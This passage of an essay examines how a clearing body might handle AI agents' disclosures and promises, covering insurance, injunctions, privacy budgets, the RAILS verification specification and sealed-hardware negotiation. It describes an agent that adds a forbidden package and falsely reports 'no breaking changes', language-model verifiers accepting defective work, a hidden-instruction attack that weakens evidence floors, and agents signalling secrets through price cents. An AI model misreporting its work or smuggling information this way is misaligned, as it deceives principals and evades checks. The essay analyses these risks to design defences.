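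Other wording is broader. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It removes claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. In April 2026, the lawyer Jonathan Hopkins presented a specimen exclusion with the same opening to underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market (Hopkins, 2026, *AI and Policy Wordings*). It also excludes promises or agreements made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent, so an insurer would not pay if C's customer service agent promised the same lorry space to two shops.

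Some insurers now cover AI-related losses that others exclude. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers losses including bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*). AIUC audits AI agents by trying to make them leak data or act dangerously, and bases its insurance prices on the results. Such a policy could, for example, cover an AI sales agent accidentally exposing customers' personal data (Fortune, 2025).

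Munich Re's aiSure insurance settles claims using measurable data on how well a model performed, according to Reinsurance News. This largely avoids arguments about the size of a loss, and it works for a model whose error rate has risen above an agreed level. A leaked forecast has no comparable measure, because the leak may be easy to detect while the damage remains unknown.

Some older policies neither include nor exclude AI, which is known as "silent" cover. According to Rosanes, the AIUC study estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. Some of these policies would probably pay claims. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that cyber, technology or general liability policies may respond to privacy losses involving biometric technology. But an insurer that didn't account for AI agents when it set its premiums has good reason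 to dispute a large claim.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. For each pair, three people used public material to judge whether the insurer covers the threat, excludes it, leaves it unclear or takes no position. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, so they treat their count as an upper limit on the cover that insurers openly offer. They did not examine paid claims.

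Leung and colleagues also identify risks that ordinary insurance handles badly. One is an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages outside its company, a combination that leaves it open to manipulation. They think such an agent should have better controls before it is insured. Most agents that trade as A, B and C do would have all three features. Another risk is a fault in a widely used model, which could bring claims from many policyholders at once.

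Agreed damages make a leak easier to net, but they can make it harder to insure. Liability policies commonly exclude sums that the policyholder owes only because it promised them in a contract. The insurer might therefore cover only what a court would have awarded without the agreement, leaving B to pay the rest of the $50,000 that it and A agreed on.

### Harms that courts try to prevent

Courts do not turn every harm into a money award. If a harm is irreparable, meaning that money would not adequately remedy it, a court can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or not to do it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court confirmed that anyone seeking a permanent injunction must show irreparable injury, show that damages are inadequate, and meet two other conditions concerning hardship and the public interest. The threatened disclosure of a trade secret often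 counts as irreparable harm, because a court cannot make the secret confidential again once it is revealed and may struggle to estimate its value.

Under the *Restatement*, a court may grant an injunction even if the contract fixes a sum for breach. A could therefore seek an order to stop B from selling the forecast, and still claim the $50,000 if B sells it anyway.

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explained the difference between injunctions and damages in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). An injunction enforces a property rule, under which anyone who wants to take something from its owner has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Damages enforce a liability rule, under which someone can take it without the owner's consent but has to pay a value that a court or another outsider sets. Some rights are inalienable, so the owner cannot sell them even to a willing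 buyer.

Suppose keeping the forecast secret is worth $80,000 to A, a broker offers B $60,000 for the forecast, and the agreed damages are $50,000. Under a liability rule alone, B can sell the forecast, pay A the $50,000 and keep $10,000. A is $30,000 worse off even though B paid in full. Under a property rule, B needs A's consent. A would want at least $80,000, so the sale does not happen. If secrecy were worth only $55,000 to A, the two could agree on a price between $55,000 and $60,000, and both would gain.

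Property rules work badly when bargaining is difficult. Calabresi and Melamed gave accidents as an example, since a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone who might be hit. C would have the same problem if it had to agree a price with each of B's 4,000 customers for the risk of accidentally leaking an address. Damages suit that risk better, and customers are better off knowing they will receive some compensation than receiving none. But the argument for damages is much weaker when a sale is deliberate, because B knows whose forecast it is and can easily ask.

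An injunction can also come too late, because a judge may take days to grant one and an agent can send a file in seconds. Once the file is sent, an order can only forbid the recipient to use the information or pass it on.

A clearing body that guarantees damages applies a liability rule to the secrets it covers. If its members treat the payment as a fee for permission, the guarantee could encourage deliberate leaks. The body could reduce this risk by stating in its rules that payment does not make a leak lawful, and by letting the secret's owner seek an injunction as well as damages.

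### Payment and performance

A clearing house can sometimes provide a substitute that is about as good as what a failed member promised. If a seller does not hand over shares, the clearing house can buy identical shares from someone else, or pay cash if it cannot find any. It could do the same with standard compute hours or pallet spaces. Outside clearing, a builder's performance bond can provide a similar substitute, since the company that issues it may hire another builder to finish the work.

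If agent B has promised agent A to keep information secret, nobody else can keep that promise for B, so a clearing body could only compensate A after a leak. Courts have a related difficulty enforcing personal promises. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at one London theater for a season, then accepted an offer from a rival. The court forbade her to sing for the rival but could not make her sing at the first theater.

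| What a member fails to do | What a clearing body can deliver | What it can only pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $900 | $900 | Nothing further |
| Supply 500 standard compute hours | The same hours from another provider | Losses from the delay |
| Carry goods on Friday | Another haulier, if one is free | Losses if the goods arrive late |
| Keep a forecast secret | Nothing | The agreed damages |
| Preserve the only copy of a file | Nothing | The cost of doing without it |
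| Avoid publishing a false accusation | Perhaps a correction | Lost business |

If the clearing body guaranteed $50,000 for each of the 4,000 addresses that C holds, a leak of the whole list would cost it $200 million. A small carrier could not post that much margin, and the other members would not want to share the loss. The clearing body would therefore probably cap its guarantee, as the Agentic Risk Standard caps what an underwriter pays. If the cap were $100,000 and the whole list leaked, each customer would receive $25.

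## Limits, records and checks in place of netting

A cap on the guarantee limits what the clearing body pays after a leak, but not how many addresses leak. The clearing body could also limit how many addresses C holds at once. If C delivers to 200 of B's customers in a week, it needs 200 addresses at a time, not 4,000. A limit of 200 would make the largest possible leak at any moment 95% smaller.

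Disclosures don't cancel each other, but a clearing body can still count and cap some of them. Under a gross limit, it adds up every exposure of one kind, subtracts nothing for exposures in the opposite direction, and allows no more once the total reaches a maximum.

### A privacy budget

The epsilons of differential privacy suit a gross limit because they add up and are never negative. Suppose B publishes noisy statistics about its customers, with an epsilon of 0.5 per release, and the clearing body caps the total at 3. Six releases reach the cap, so the clearing body blocks a seventh.

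At a total of 3, an observer who initially estimates a 1% chance that a particular customer is in the data can raise that estimate to at most 17%. The seventh release would have increased the maximum to 25%.

Rogers and colleagues named this kind of rule a privacy filter in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) and proved that it works even if the publisher chooses each epsilon after seeing earlier results. B could therefore use an epsilon of 2 for one precise release and divide the remaining 1 among several rough ones. A privacy odometer keeps what *DDUO* (2021) describes as a running upper bound on the total privacy loss, but sets no cap.

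Unlike a credit limit, a privacy budget does not refill. If B may owe A up to $1,000 and repays it all, B can borrow $1,000 again, but nothing B does restores epsilon that has been used. The clearing body also needs a rule about who may use the budget, since a rival could exhaust it by asking six pointless questions.

*PlanTwin* (2026) tested what happens when such a budget runs out. Its agents get planning help from a cloud service, and a gatekeeper limits how much they may reveal about each object they work with. Over 58 tasks, the agents used up their budgets in all ten domains, and the gatekeeper began to withhold information. The average score for plan quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but in coding, where several tasks involved the same objects, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

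### Text, collusion and several clearing bodies

Most of what agents send one another is ordinary text, which has no epsilon unless somebody builds measured randomness into the system. An agent can also disclose a fact without stating it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) counts paraphrases, confirmations, denials and selective edits as disclosures. If B's agent tells C that A will not run short in week 1 or week 2, and then refuses to discuss week 3, the refusal strongly suggests that A will run short that week. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that requests for confirmation were the main route to disclosure in their longer exchanges. Even where each step has an epsilon, accounting for a whole session of an agent's queries is an open problem, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026).

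*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tries to meter text directly. A small local model reads the private documents with help from a larger model in the cloud, and a ledger counts each answer against a budget measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In one test, the documents contained a secret code with a million possible values, which amounts to 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the upper bound on the chance of recovering the code was 34%. With a budget of 16 nats, the bound guaranteed nothing, because that is more information than the code contains.

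The median answer used 10 nats. A budget of 16 nats barely affected accuracy, but it was too large to protect this code. The cloud model never received the code outside an answer in 48 trials, though this doesn't guarantee that it never will. Step-by-step solutions to math problems used 52 to 72 nats on average. A ledger counts the most an answer could reveal, so it may block harmless answers.

Recipients can defeat a per-recipient cap by sharing what they learn. Suppose B may release statistics up to an epsilon of 3 to each recipient, and gives six releases to C and six different ones to a fourth company, D. If C and D pool them, the total epsilon is 6, and the observer's 1% can become 80%. Pooling would add nothing if B had given both companies the same six releases. A single cap for all recipients is safer, but they must all share one budget.

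One company can also pose as several recipients. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an operator can deploy the same agent specification as many instances, each behaving as a distinct entity. If each instance had its own cap of 3, ten instances could collect 30 for the same principal, so the cap should apply to the principal.

The same problem arises if B reports to three clearing bodies. Each could allow a total of 3 and keep correct records while B's combined total reached 9. The three bodies could agree on a cap of 1 each, but B couldn't then use spare allowance from one body at another. Or they could keep a common total, but each would then learn something about B's business elsewhere.

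### RAILS

A cap limits how much an agent does, but somebody still has to check whether the agent did what it promised. In *RAILS*, a specification published in June, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI propose a clearing system built around that check.

In one of their examples, a user wants a 100-watt laptop charger and gives an agent a limit of $60. The agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45 from an approved merchant. The agent had permission, the payment was valid and the merchant shipped what the agent ordered, so an ordinary card dispute offers no remedy. RAILS would compare the charger with what the user had asked for and find that the agent failed.

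The process has five main parts:

1. **Obligation.** The parties sign a record of the task, the forbidden actions, the test for success, the fee and the deadline. They also set a floor, which is the weakest grade of evidence that can justify a payment.
2. **Evidence.** After the agent acts, the agent and any outside systems submit evidence, each item with a grade.
3. **Verifiers.** Several programs, and sometimes a person, examine the evidence. Each gives a verdict and lists the items it relied on.
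4. **Decision.** The system ignores any verifier that relied on evidence below the floor. It combines the other verdicts, assigns fault and estimates the loss.
5. **Settlement and finality.** An instruction to pay, refund or keep collateral goes to a payment system. It stays provisional until the evidence meets the floor, confidence is high enough, no conflict between verifiers remains and the time for appeals has run out.

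There are six grades of evidence.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's own report |
| SIGN | A report the agent has signed, which shows who made the claim but not that it is true |
| WIT | A statement signed by an outside witness |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result |
| ATT | A record from tamper-resistant hardware or a similarly protected system |
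| PROOF | A mathematical proof that a computation was correct |

RAILS does not rank witnesses above or below receipts, because a witness reports having seen something and a receipt records that a system processed it. A verifier that relies on one of each gets the grade SIGN, the highest grade below both, so combining two medium-grade items never produces a strong one.

In the main worked example, a company called Acme hires an agent for $1,500 to fix a bug that charges customers twice. The agent posts $500 in collateral and may not add outside software without approval. It fixes the bug but adds a forbidden package, then reports "no breaking changes." A language model verifier accepts the report and passes the work, but its verdict doesn't count because it lists the report among its evidence and the floor is ATT. An automatic check of the code finds the package. Acme pays $1,300 and keeps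 $200 for the cost of removing the package, and the collateral stays locked for a 24-hour appeal period.

The example does not quite follow the default rule for combining verdicts, which is a majority weighted by each verifier's reliability. Only one of the five remaining verifiers reported the package, and the human reviewer missed it, so the example seems to need another rule that one definite breach is enough.

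**Scores and bands.** Before the agent starts, RAILS gives the job an exposure score based on six inputs:

- authority risk, or how much the agent may do
- the value at risk
- the ambiguity of the instructions
- irreversibility
- the agent's history
- the sensitivity of the field, such as medicine or law.

The default score is a weighted sum, scaled to a common range. It places the job in one of four bands.

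| Band | Checks | Settlement | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One automatic check | Instant | None |
| Moderate | Automatic check and a judgment of the content | Short appeal period | Small |
| Elevated | Several verifiers | Held in escrow | Moderate |
| Critical | Several verifiers and a human arbiter | Long delay before finality | Full |

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan liken the bands to the margin that a central counterparty collects, since both rise with risk. They say the comparison holds only for purely financial risks. A central counterparty deals with capital posted against a position, whereas RAILS must also consider whether the agent did the job, who was at fault and whether the evidence is good enough. RAILS therefore uses checks and delays as well as collateral.

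RAILS also has no default fund. It would determine how much collateral a party must post and when to take it, but other institutions would hold the collateral and absorb any losses that exceed it. RAILS assesses each obligation separately, so it does not provide the netting that gives a clearing house much of its value.

RAILS is a company's specification for its own product. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say that the clearing decision is already deployed, as is a score that estimates how reliable each of an agent's outputs is, but that the rules on margin and collateral still need testing at scale. There appear to be no published reports of independent tests or of deployments outside the company.

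In their own tests, which used synthetic cases, nine language models judged completion reports, some of which described defective work. When the reports had no stronger evidence behind them, the models accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that accepted none also rejected at least half of the legitimate work. With the floor in place, no defective work got through, but that follows from the rule itself, since the floor excludes bare reports. More usefully, the tests showed that a model's caution is no substitute for evidence. When the researchers paired honest and false reports with the same wording, no model accepted the honest ones more often.

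*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, applied the grades to merchants' websites. It also assigned bands, but described them as an illustration because there are no data on real outcomes to calibrate them.

### What a single score hides

RAILS puts money, permanence and ambiguity on one scale, though it does not do this for witnesses and receipts. Whoever deploys RAILS chooses the numbers, but suppose each input is rated from 0 to 1, all six inputs have equal weight, and the bands change at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose also that there are two jobs. One is to tidy a server for 50 cents, which involves deleting the only copy of a shop's order history. The other is to pay a refundable deposit of $20,000.

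| Input | Delete the only copy | Pay the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority risk | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value at risk | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Ambiguity | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Irreversibility | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent's history | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Band | Low | Moderate |

The permanent deletion gets one automatic check, while the refundable payment gets two checks and an appeal period, because the deletion's low price has offset the highest possible irreversibility.

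This has much the same effect on the decision as netting, though it is not netting in the strict sense, because no input is negative and raising one never lowers the score. A job with little money at stake is allowed more permanent harm, even though the low price doesn't make the harm less permanent.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. For irreversibility alone to put a job in the elevated band, it needs a weight of at least 0.5. The weights of the other five inputs then add up to at most 0.5, so a fully reversible job with the worst rating on everything else could never reach the critical band. At most two inputs can have a weight of 0.5, and if two do, the other four have a weight of zero.

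The company's simulation of the score does not test this weakness. It varied the value of jobs from $1 to $100,000 and required stronger evidence for more valuable jobs but, as described, included no low-value jobs with large permanent consequences.

A deployment could use the highest of the six ratings instead of the weighted sum. This would satisfy RAILS's only mathematical requirement, that raising an input never lowers the score, and it would put the deletion in the critical band. But a job rated 0.7 on every input would then score the same as a job rated 0.7 on one input and 0 on the rest.

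Separate limits avoid both problems. For C, they might look like this:

| Exposure | C's limit | What makes room again |
|---|---|---|
| Money owed | $5,000 net | Payment, or an opposite debt |
| Customers' addresses held | 200 | Deletion, if the clearing body can verify it |
| Statistics about customers | Total epsilon of 3 | Nothing |
| Irreversible actions | None without approval | A new approval each time |
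| Pallet spaces promised for one Friday | 100 | Delivery, release, or identical spaces owed in return |

An action goes ahead only if it stays within every limit, and spare room under one limit cannot make up for an excess under another. Money and identical pallet spaces can still be netted.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues take a similar approach in their score for merchants' websites. They report some problems separately because the score must not average them away. One such problem is a total price that an agent with a fixed budget cannot work out.

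Separate limits can still miss dangerous combinations, such as when one agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can message outsiders. A clearing body would need extra rules for these combinations. Someone would also have to choose and defend each limit, which takes more work than choosing six weights.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Even a critical score would not save the order history. RAILS chooses the verifiers and collects collateral before the agent acts, but the verifiers examine the work afterwards. RAILS can then withhold payment or keep the collateral, but neither restores the order history. For an action like this, the clearing body has to hold back the action itself.

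Suppose an irreversible action gains 30 with probability 0.6 and loses 40 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 2.

Now suppose the agent can learn the outcome first, at a cost of 1, and act only if the outcome is good. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 17.

A rule that only asked whether the action was worthwhile on average would let it go ahead and give up 15.

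Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible choice quasi-option value. The idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and from work by Claude Henry in the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. Because development is permanent and people may learn more later, leaving the land alone for now has an extra value. This value doesn't depend on risk aversion, and the example above assumes none. The OECD's cost-benefit guidance lists three necessary conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

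If the agent could undo a bad outcome at a loss of 2, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 2 = 17.2, slightly better than waiting. So a clearing body has little reason to hold actions that agents can reverse at a small loss.

Waiting is also a mistake when bad outcomes are rare enough. For an action that is worthwhile on average, waiting avoids an expected loss equal to the chance of a bad outcome times the size of the loss. If the chance in the example were 1%, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, which is less than the check costs.

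Real checks make mistakes. If the check missed a quarter of the bad outcomes and wrongly blocked a fifth of the good ones, waiting would be worth

0.8 × 18 − 0.25 × 16 − 1 = 9.4.

That is still better than 2. Delay can also reduce the gain, for example if A is ordering stock for a weekend sale. With a perfect check, waiting remains better unless the delay cuts the gain from 30 to less than 5. But if A will get no new information by Monday, waiting until then has no benefit.

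An agent may have no reason to wait if someone else bears the loss. Suppose B's customers bear the loss of 40 and C keeps the gain of 30. For C, acting now is worth 18 and waiting is worth 17, so C acts. For everyone together, acting now is still worth 2 and waiting 17. A clearing body can improve on C's decision here, even if it knows no more than C.

### Standard terms and admission rules

Limits work best when the clearing body knows what each promise means. If B promises A "reasonable care" with A's forecast and C promises B "strict confidence" about B's customers, a program cannot easily compare the two promises. A standard confidentiality term could state what it covers, who may receive the information, when the duty ends and who can release the recipient from it. The clearing body could then count these promises and check when they expire, but it still could not cancel one against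 another.

Published terms often fall short of this. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 online merchants, nearly all of them retailers. They could work out the total price, including tax and shipping, for only 18 of them using the pages that a simple, openly automated program could read. An agent with a fixed budget would have to guess the total at the others. The true number may be higher than 18, because an AI model that audited this part of the test disagreed with 43% of the failures it reviewed.

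The researchers also examined four large merchants closely, and none published enough information to settle every condition of a sample purchase. Where the terms did settle a condition, the only record of them before the purchase was the agent's own. That record is evidence of grade SELF, so a clearing body that required any higher grade could not have used it. A standard term would need the merchant's signature as well as clear wording.

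Standard terms also make it harder to weaken an agreement without anyone noticing. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe an attack in which someone pastes in a task description containing hidden instructions, and the resulting agreement accepts weaker evidence than the parties intended. They recommend approved templates with a floor that neither party can lower, and signatures on the finished agreement instead of the original description. A party that signs without reading is still at risk, and any flaw in a template will appear in every agreement that uses it.

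A clearing body can also decide whom to admit. It could require each agent to have:

- a verified principal who accepts liability
- collateral, insurance or a guarantor for the harms that money can repair
- a record of its promises that survives a crash or a change of model
- a list of the irreversible actions its tools can perform.

RAILS adds a "Clearing Passport," a record of an agent's past results and disputes, which could help the clearing body decide how closely to check a newcomer. But de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan warn that it could become an unfair label, because an agent that performed badly a year ago may since have improved. A clean record can also be out of date if the operator has since replaced the model behind the agent.

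### A register of what is outstanding

A clearing house records every trade its members submit. A clearing body for agents could keep a similar register of disclosures and promises, without netting them against each other. A disclosure would stay on the register until the information was deleted or lost its value, and a promise would stay until it was kept or released.

| Outstanding | Who holds or owes it | Whom it protects or benefits | When it ends |
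|---|---|---|---|
| A's demand forecast | B | A | When the forecast is out of date |
| 200 customers' addresses | C | B's customers | On deletion after this week's deliveries |
| 70 pallet spaces on Friday | C | A | After delivery, or if A releases C |
| 50 pallet spaces on Friday | C | B | After delivery, or if B releases C |

C has only 100 spaces, so the last two entries conflict. Neither A nor B could tell this from its own contract, but the clearing body could warn all three before Friday. If B failed, A could use the register to show the liquidator that the forecast was on B's servers and that B owed a duty to keep it secret. If C leaked its list, the clearing body would know whose customers to warn.

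The register will omit anything that nobody reports. An agent that shares too much by accident probably won't record the disclosure, and an agent that sells a secret has an incentive not to. RAILS has the same limitation, because it evaluates only the evidence that the agent and outside systems submit. The clearing body could compare entries with server logs, but it would have to read more of its members' traffic.

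The register need not contain the secrets themselves, though replacing them with hashes may not be enough. Suppose an entry contains only a hash of the week in which A will run short. If there are eight possible weeks, anyone who can read the entry can hash all eight and see which one matches. A random label that reveals nothing about the contents would be safer. (A body that also held the secrets would create a larger risk.)

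Even with random labels, the register shows who depends on whom. If A started sending forecasts to B's main rival, B could guess that A planned to change suppliers. Each member should therefore see only the entries that concern it. The clearing body would still see every entry, and a thief who copied the register would learn which companies hold the most valuable data.

### Delay, approvals and surveillance

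All of these measures cost money, and many agent payments are too small to justify spending much. The average x402 payment is about 32 cents, so a one-cent check would add about 3%. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede that a $5 job cannot justify six verifiers. They note that a human arbiter takes minutes or hours, so most jobs need a check that runs instantly. In their simulation, setting a high floor for every job let nothing through. Lowering it for cheap jobs raised the share that got through to 40.7%.

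Approvals take people's time. In the replay of agents' tool calls described earlier, harmless runs would have needed about 1.6 approvals each on average. A company with 500 such runs a day would face 800 requests, which would take almost seven hours to review at 30 seconds each. The reviewer would probably soon start approving requests without reading them. Approval therefore protects more if the clearing body reserves it for actions that are both irreversible and costly, and lets agents carry out reversible ones and report them afterwards.

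The harms of surveillance are harder to measure, and they also affect people who aren't members. B's customers would appear in a register they never joined, and the clearing body would hold another copy of their information. It could reduce these harms by recording only that C holds 200 addresses, without listing them. But if C then leaked the list, the clearing body would have to ask B whom to warn.

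Short-lived exposures may not need an entry. Information about C's spare capacity today is useless tomorrow, so recording every message about it would create a permanent record of something that would otherwise soon stop mattering. The forecast and the addresses stay useful for longer, and A or B's customers may need to know months later who still has them.

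## Passing information through a sealed intermediary

A register has to list who holds A's forecast because recipients normally keep what they learn. Unlike an employee, a software agent can be made to forget the forecast. Its operator can start a fresh copy, let the copy read the forecast, take one answer from it, and then erase the copy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives privacy as one reason to design AI systems that forget, since people may not share their medical history with a system that keeps it.

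Unlike netting, erasure doesn't depend on a disclosure in return. It leaves A as safe as if the disclosure had been cancelled, provided B's agent had no chance to pass the forecast on or act on it first. It is hard for A to be sure that B's agent had no such chance.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Reliable forgetting would be especially useful to people who sell information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out a paradox in this trade: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". By then he need not pay for it.

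Suppose A offers to sell a study of shoppers' habits to D, which makes cleaning products. If A lets D read the study first, D can decline to buy it and still use what it read. If A refuses, D may offer only what an average study is worth, so A has little reason to sell a good one. Arrow thought the law could solve only part of this problem, because using information tends to reveal it and the boundaries between pieces of information are hard to define.

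Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can know beforehand whether information is relevant. D is instead unsure whether A can produce a good study and will honestly hand it over. A's reputation could then partly replace inspection. But D would still need to see the study to find out how much of it D already knew.

### Agents that inspect and forget

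Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, in which agents read information before deciding whether to buy it. (The conference version is *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*.) A purchase works as follows:

1. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget.
2. Sellers' agents search their principals' documents and reply with quotes. Each quote contains a full passage and its price.
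3. The buyer's agent narrows the quotes down to three, reads them and decides which to buy, if any.
4. The sellers of the chosen passages receive their price, and the system erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory.
5. The agent can ask follow-up questions. It then writes an answer for its principal using only what it bought.

The market held 725 papers about language models. GPT-4 bought only the passage known to contain the answer about 17% more often when it could read the passages than when it saw only titles. For GPT-3.5 the increase was about 5%. When agents could not read before buying, their answers stopped improving after they had spent about $50 in market credits. These 2023 models sometimes behaved oddly. Llama 2 avoided cheap passages, and GPT-3.5 often bought the same information twice unless the prompt made it argue both sides first.

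The experiment shows that inspection helps buyers, but not that sellers can rely on a buyer's agent to forget what it inspected. The marketplace controlled every buyer's agent, so none could keep a copy. A real buyer might run the agent on its own computer, where it could keep one. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, analyze a promise to forget as a move in a game and show that a credible promise can resolve Arrow's paradox. They note that a program could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it.

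An agent inspecting the information may also miss things its principal would have noticed. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) objects that the agent can lack related information the buyer already has. For example, D's staff may know that the firm behind A's survey is unreliable.

### NDAI agreements

Sealed hardware, technically called a trusted execution environment, is one way to prevent hidden copies. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system. It can also prove which program it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a hash of the program together with a random number, chosen by whoever is checking, that shows the signature is new. A can demand this proof, called an attestation, before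 it sends any data.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, put two negotiating agents inside such hardware. (The name combines NDA, a non-disclosure agreement, with AI.) They consider an inventor who needs an investor:

1. Both decide whether to use the sealed program. If either refuses, they bargain in the ordinary way.
2. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
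3. Inside the hardware, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines or time runs out, the program deletes the session.

Let ω be what the invention is worth with the investor's help, and α the fraction of ω that the inventor could earn alone. In ordinary bargaining, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns αω. Inside the hardware, the agents split the gain from cooperating, (1 − α)ω, equally, so the price is

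αω + (1 − α)ω/2 = (1 + α)ω/2.

If the invention is worth $100,000 and the inventor could earn $40,000 alone, the price is $70,000 and each side is $30,000 better off. Stephenson and colleagues prove that with perfect agents and secure enough hardware, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium.

The model then lets the investor's agent make mistakes about the price. The budget limits overpayment, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the price in the formula. If inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor's share is 60%, then without a budget, errors of up to 0.4 in either direction wipe out the investor's expected gain. With a budget, the investor can tolerate errors of up to 0.6.

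The claim that these safeguards preserve most of the gains is too optimistic. Offers are as likely to be too low as too high, and the inventor's agent rejects every low one, so half the deals fail. The investor's agent could add a little to each offer, but by the paper's calculation this benefits the investor only if the inventor's share is below half, and in this model the share, (1 + α)/2, is always above half. It would help more if the inventor's agent accepted any price above what the inventor could earn alone.

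Agents may also reveal less than the theory assumes. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention and had another model score, from 0 to 1, how much they revealed.

| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in sealed hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in sealed hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in sealed hardware, and an attestation check passes | 0.47 |
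| It is in sealed hardware, but the check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model more guarded, but a passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. The second row is also a concern because it suggests that a dishonest host could get more information from an agent simply by claiming to be secure. A principal could avoid this by having ordinary software check the attestation before the agent receives the secret, but the agent would still have to be willing to talk. When Bottazzi and Park tried sealed negotiations in the board game Diplomacy, the agents formed fewer and weaker alliances.

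### Do two price ranges overlap?

Agents can answer some questions without negotiating. Suppose A will pay at most $45 for a case of soap and B will accept at least $40. Each knows only that the other's limit is a whole number from $1 to $64, with every value equally likely. They send their limits to a sealed program that reports whether a deal is possible and then erases both numbers.

The program returns "yes." B now knows that A's limit is at least $40, which leaves 25 of the 64 possible values. A knows that B's limit is at most $45, which leaves 45 of the 64. Neither has seen the other's number, but the program cannot erase what they have learned, because the answer has left the enclosure.

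B can learn much more by asking repeatedly with false limits.

| Limit B enters | Answer | What A's limit could be |
|---|---|---|
| $33 | Yes | $33 to $64 |
| $49 | No | $33 to $48 |
| $41 | Yes | $41 to $48 |
| $45 | Yes | $45 to $48 |
| $47 | No | $45 or $46 |
| $46 | No | $45 |

Each answer halves the range, so six are enough for 64 possibilities. If A's limit were in cents, there would be 6,400 possibilities, but B would need at most 13 questions.

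The program could discourage false limits by treating every yes as a binding sale at the midpoint. If B entered $33, it would have to sell at $39, below its true minimum. But B could start at $64 and come down a dollar at a time. It would be refused 19 times without penalty, then sell at $45, the most A will pay. The program also needs to limit the number of attempts, perhaps to one per order, much as a privacy budget limits releases.

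Language models that negotiate a price can reveal more than a fixed comparison, which outputs only one word. If prices can include cents, B's agent could agree to $42.03, using the 3 cents to tell B that A will run short in week 3. Rounding prices to whole dollars would close that channel. Models also leak information by accident, and Duddu and He found that sealing the hardware does not stop a model from revealing private inputs in its answers. They trained models to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. In their tests, little private information got through, and performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points.

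Sometimes the answer to a single question reveals the whole secret. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where merely announcing a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programs. Similarly, if B may ask whether A will run short in week 3, B can learn the secret without seeing the forecast.

### Computing without a trusted host

Secure multiparty computation lets parties calculate a joint result without showing their inputs to one another or to a host. A simple version adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits of each sum. Suppose A has 45 and B has 40. A splits 45 into 71, chosen at random, and 74, which add up to 145 and so leave 45. It keeps 71 and sends 74 to B. B splits 40 into 22 and 18, keeps 22 and sends 18 to A. A adds 71 and 18 to get 89, and B adds 74 and 22 to get 96. They exchange these totals and add them to get 185. The last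 two digits are 85, the sum of 45 and 40.

The 74 reveals nothing by itself, since A chose the other part at random. The method hides the inputs during the calculation, but the result can still reveal them. A can subtract its own 45 from the total of 85 to get B's 40. A and B would reveal less by computing only whether one limit is higher than the other, though this takes more rounds of messages.

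Simple comparisons now require few resources. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a model that makes 12,624 comparisons per prediction in 37 rounds, with each server sending about half a megabyte. A and B need only one comparison. The figures leave out a preparatory phase, which the researchers did not time.

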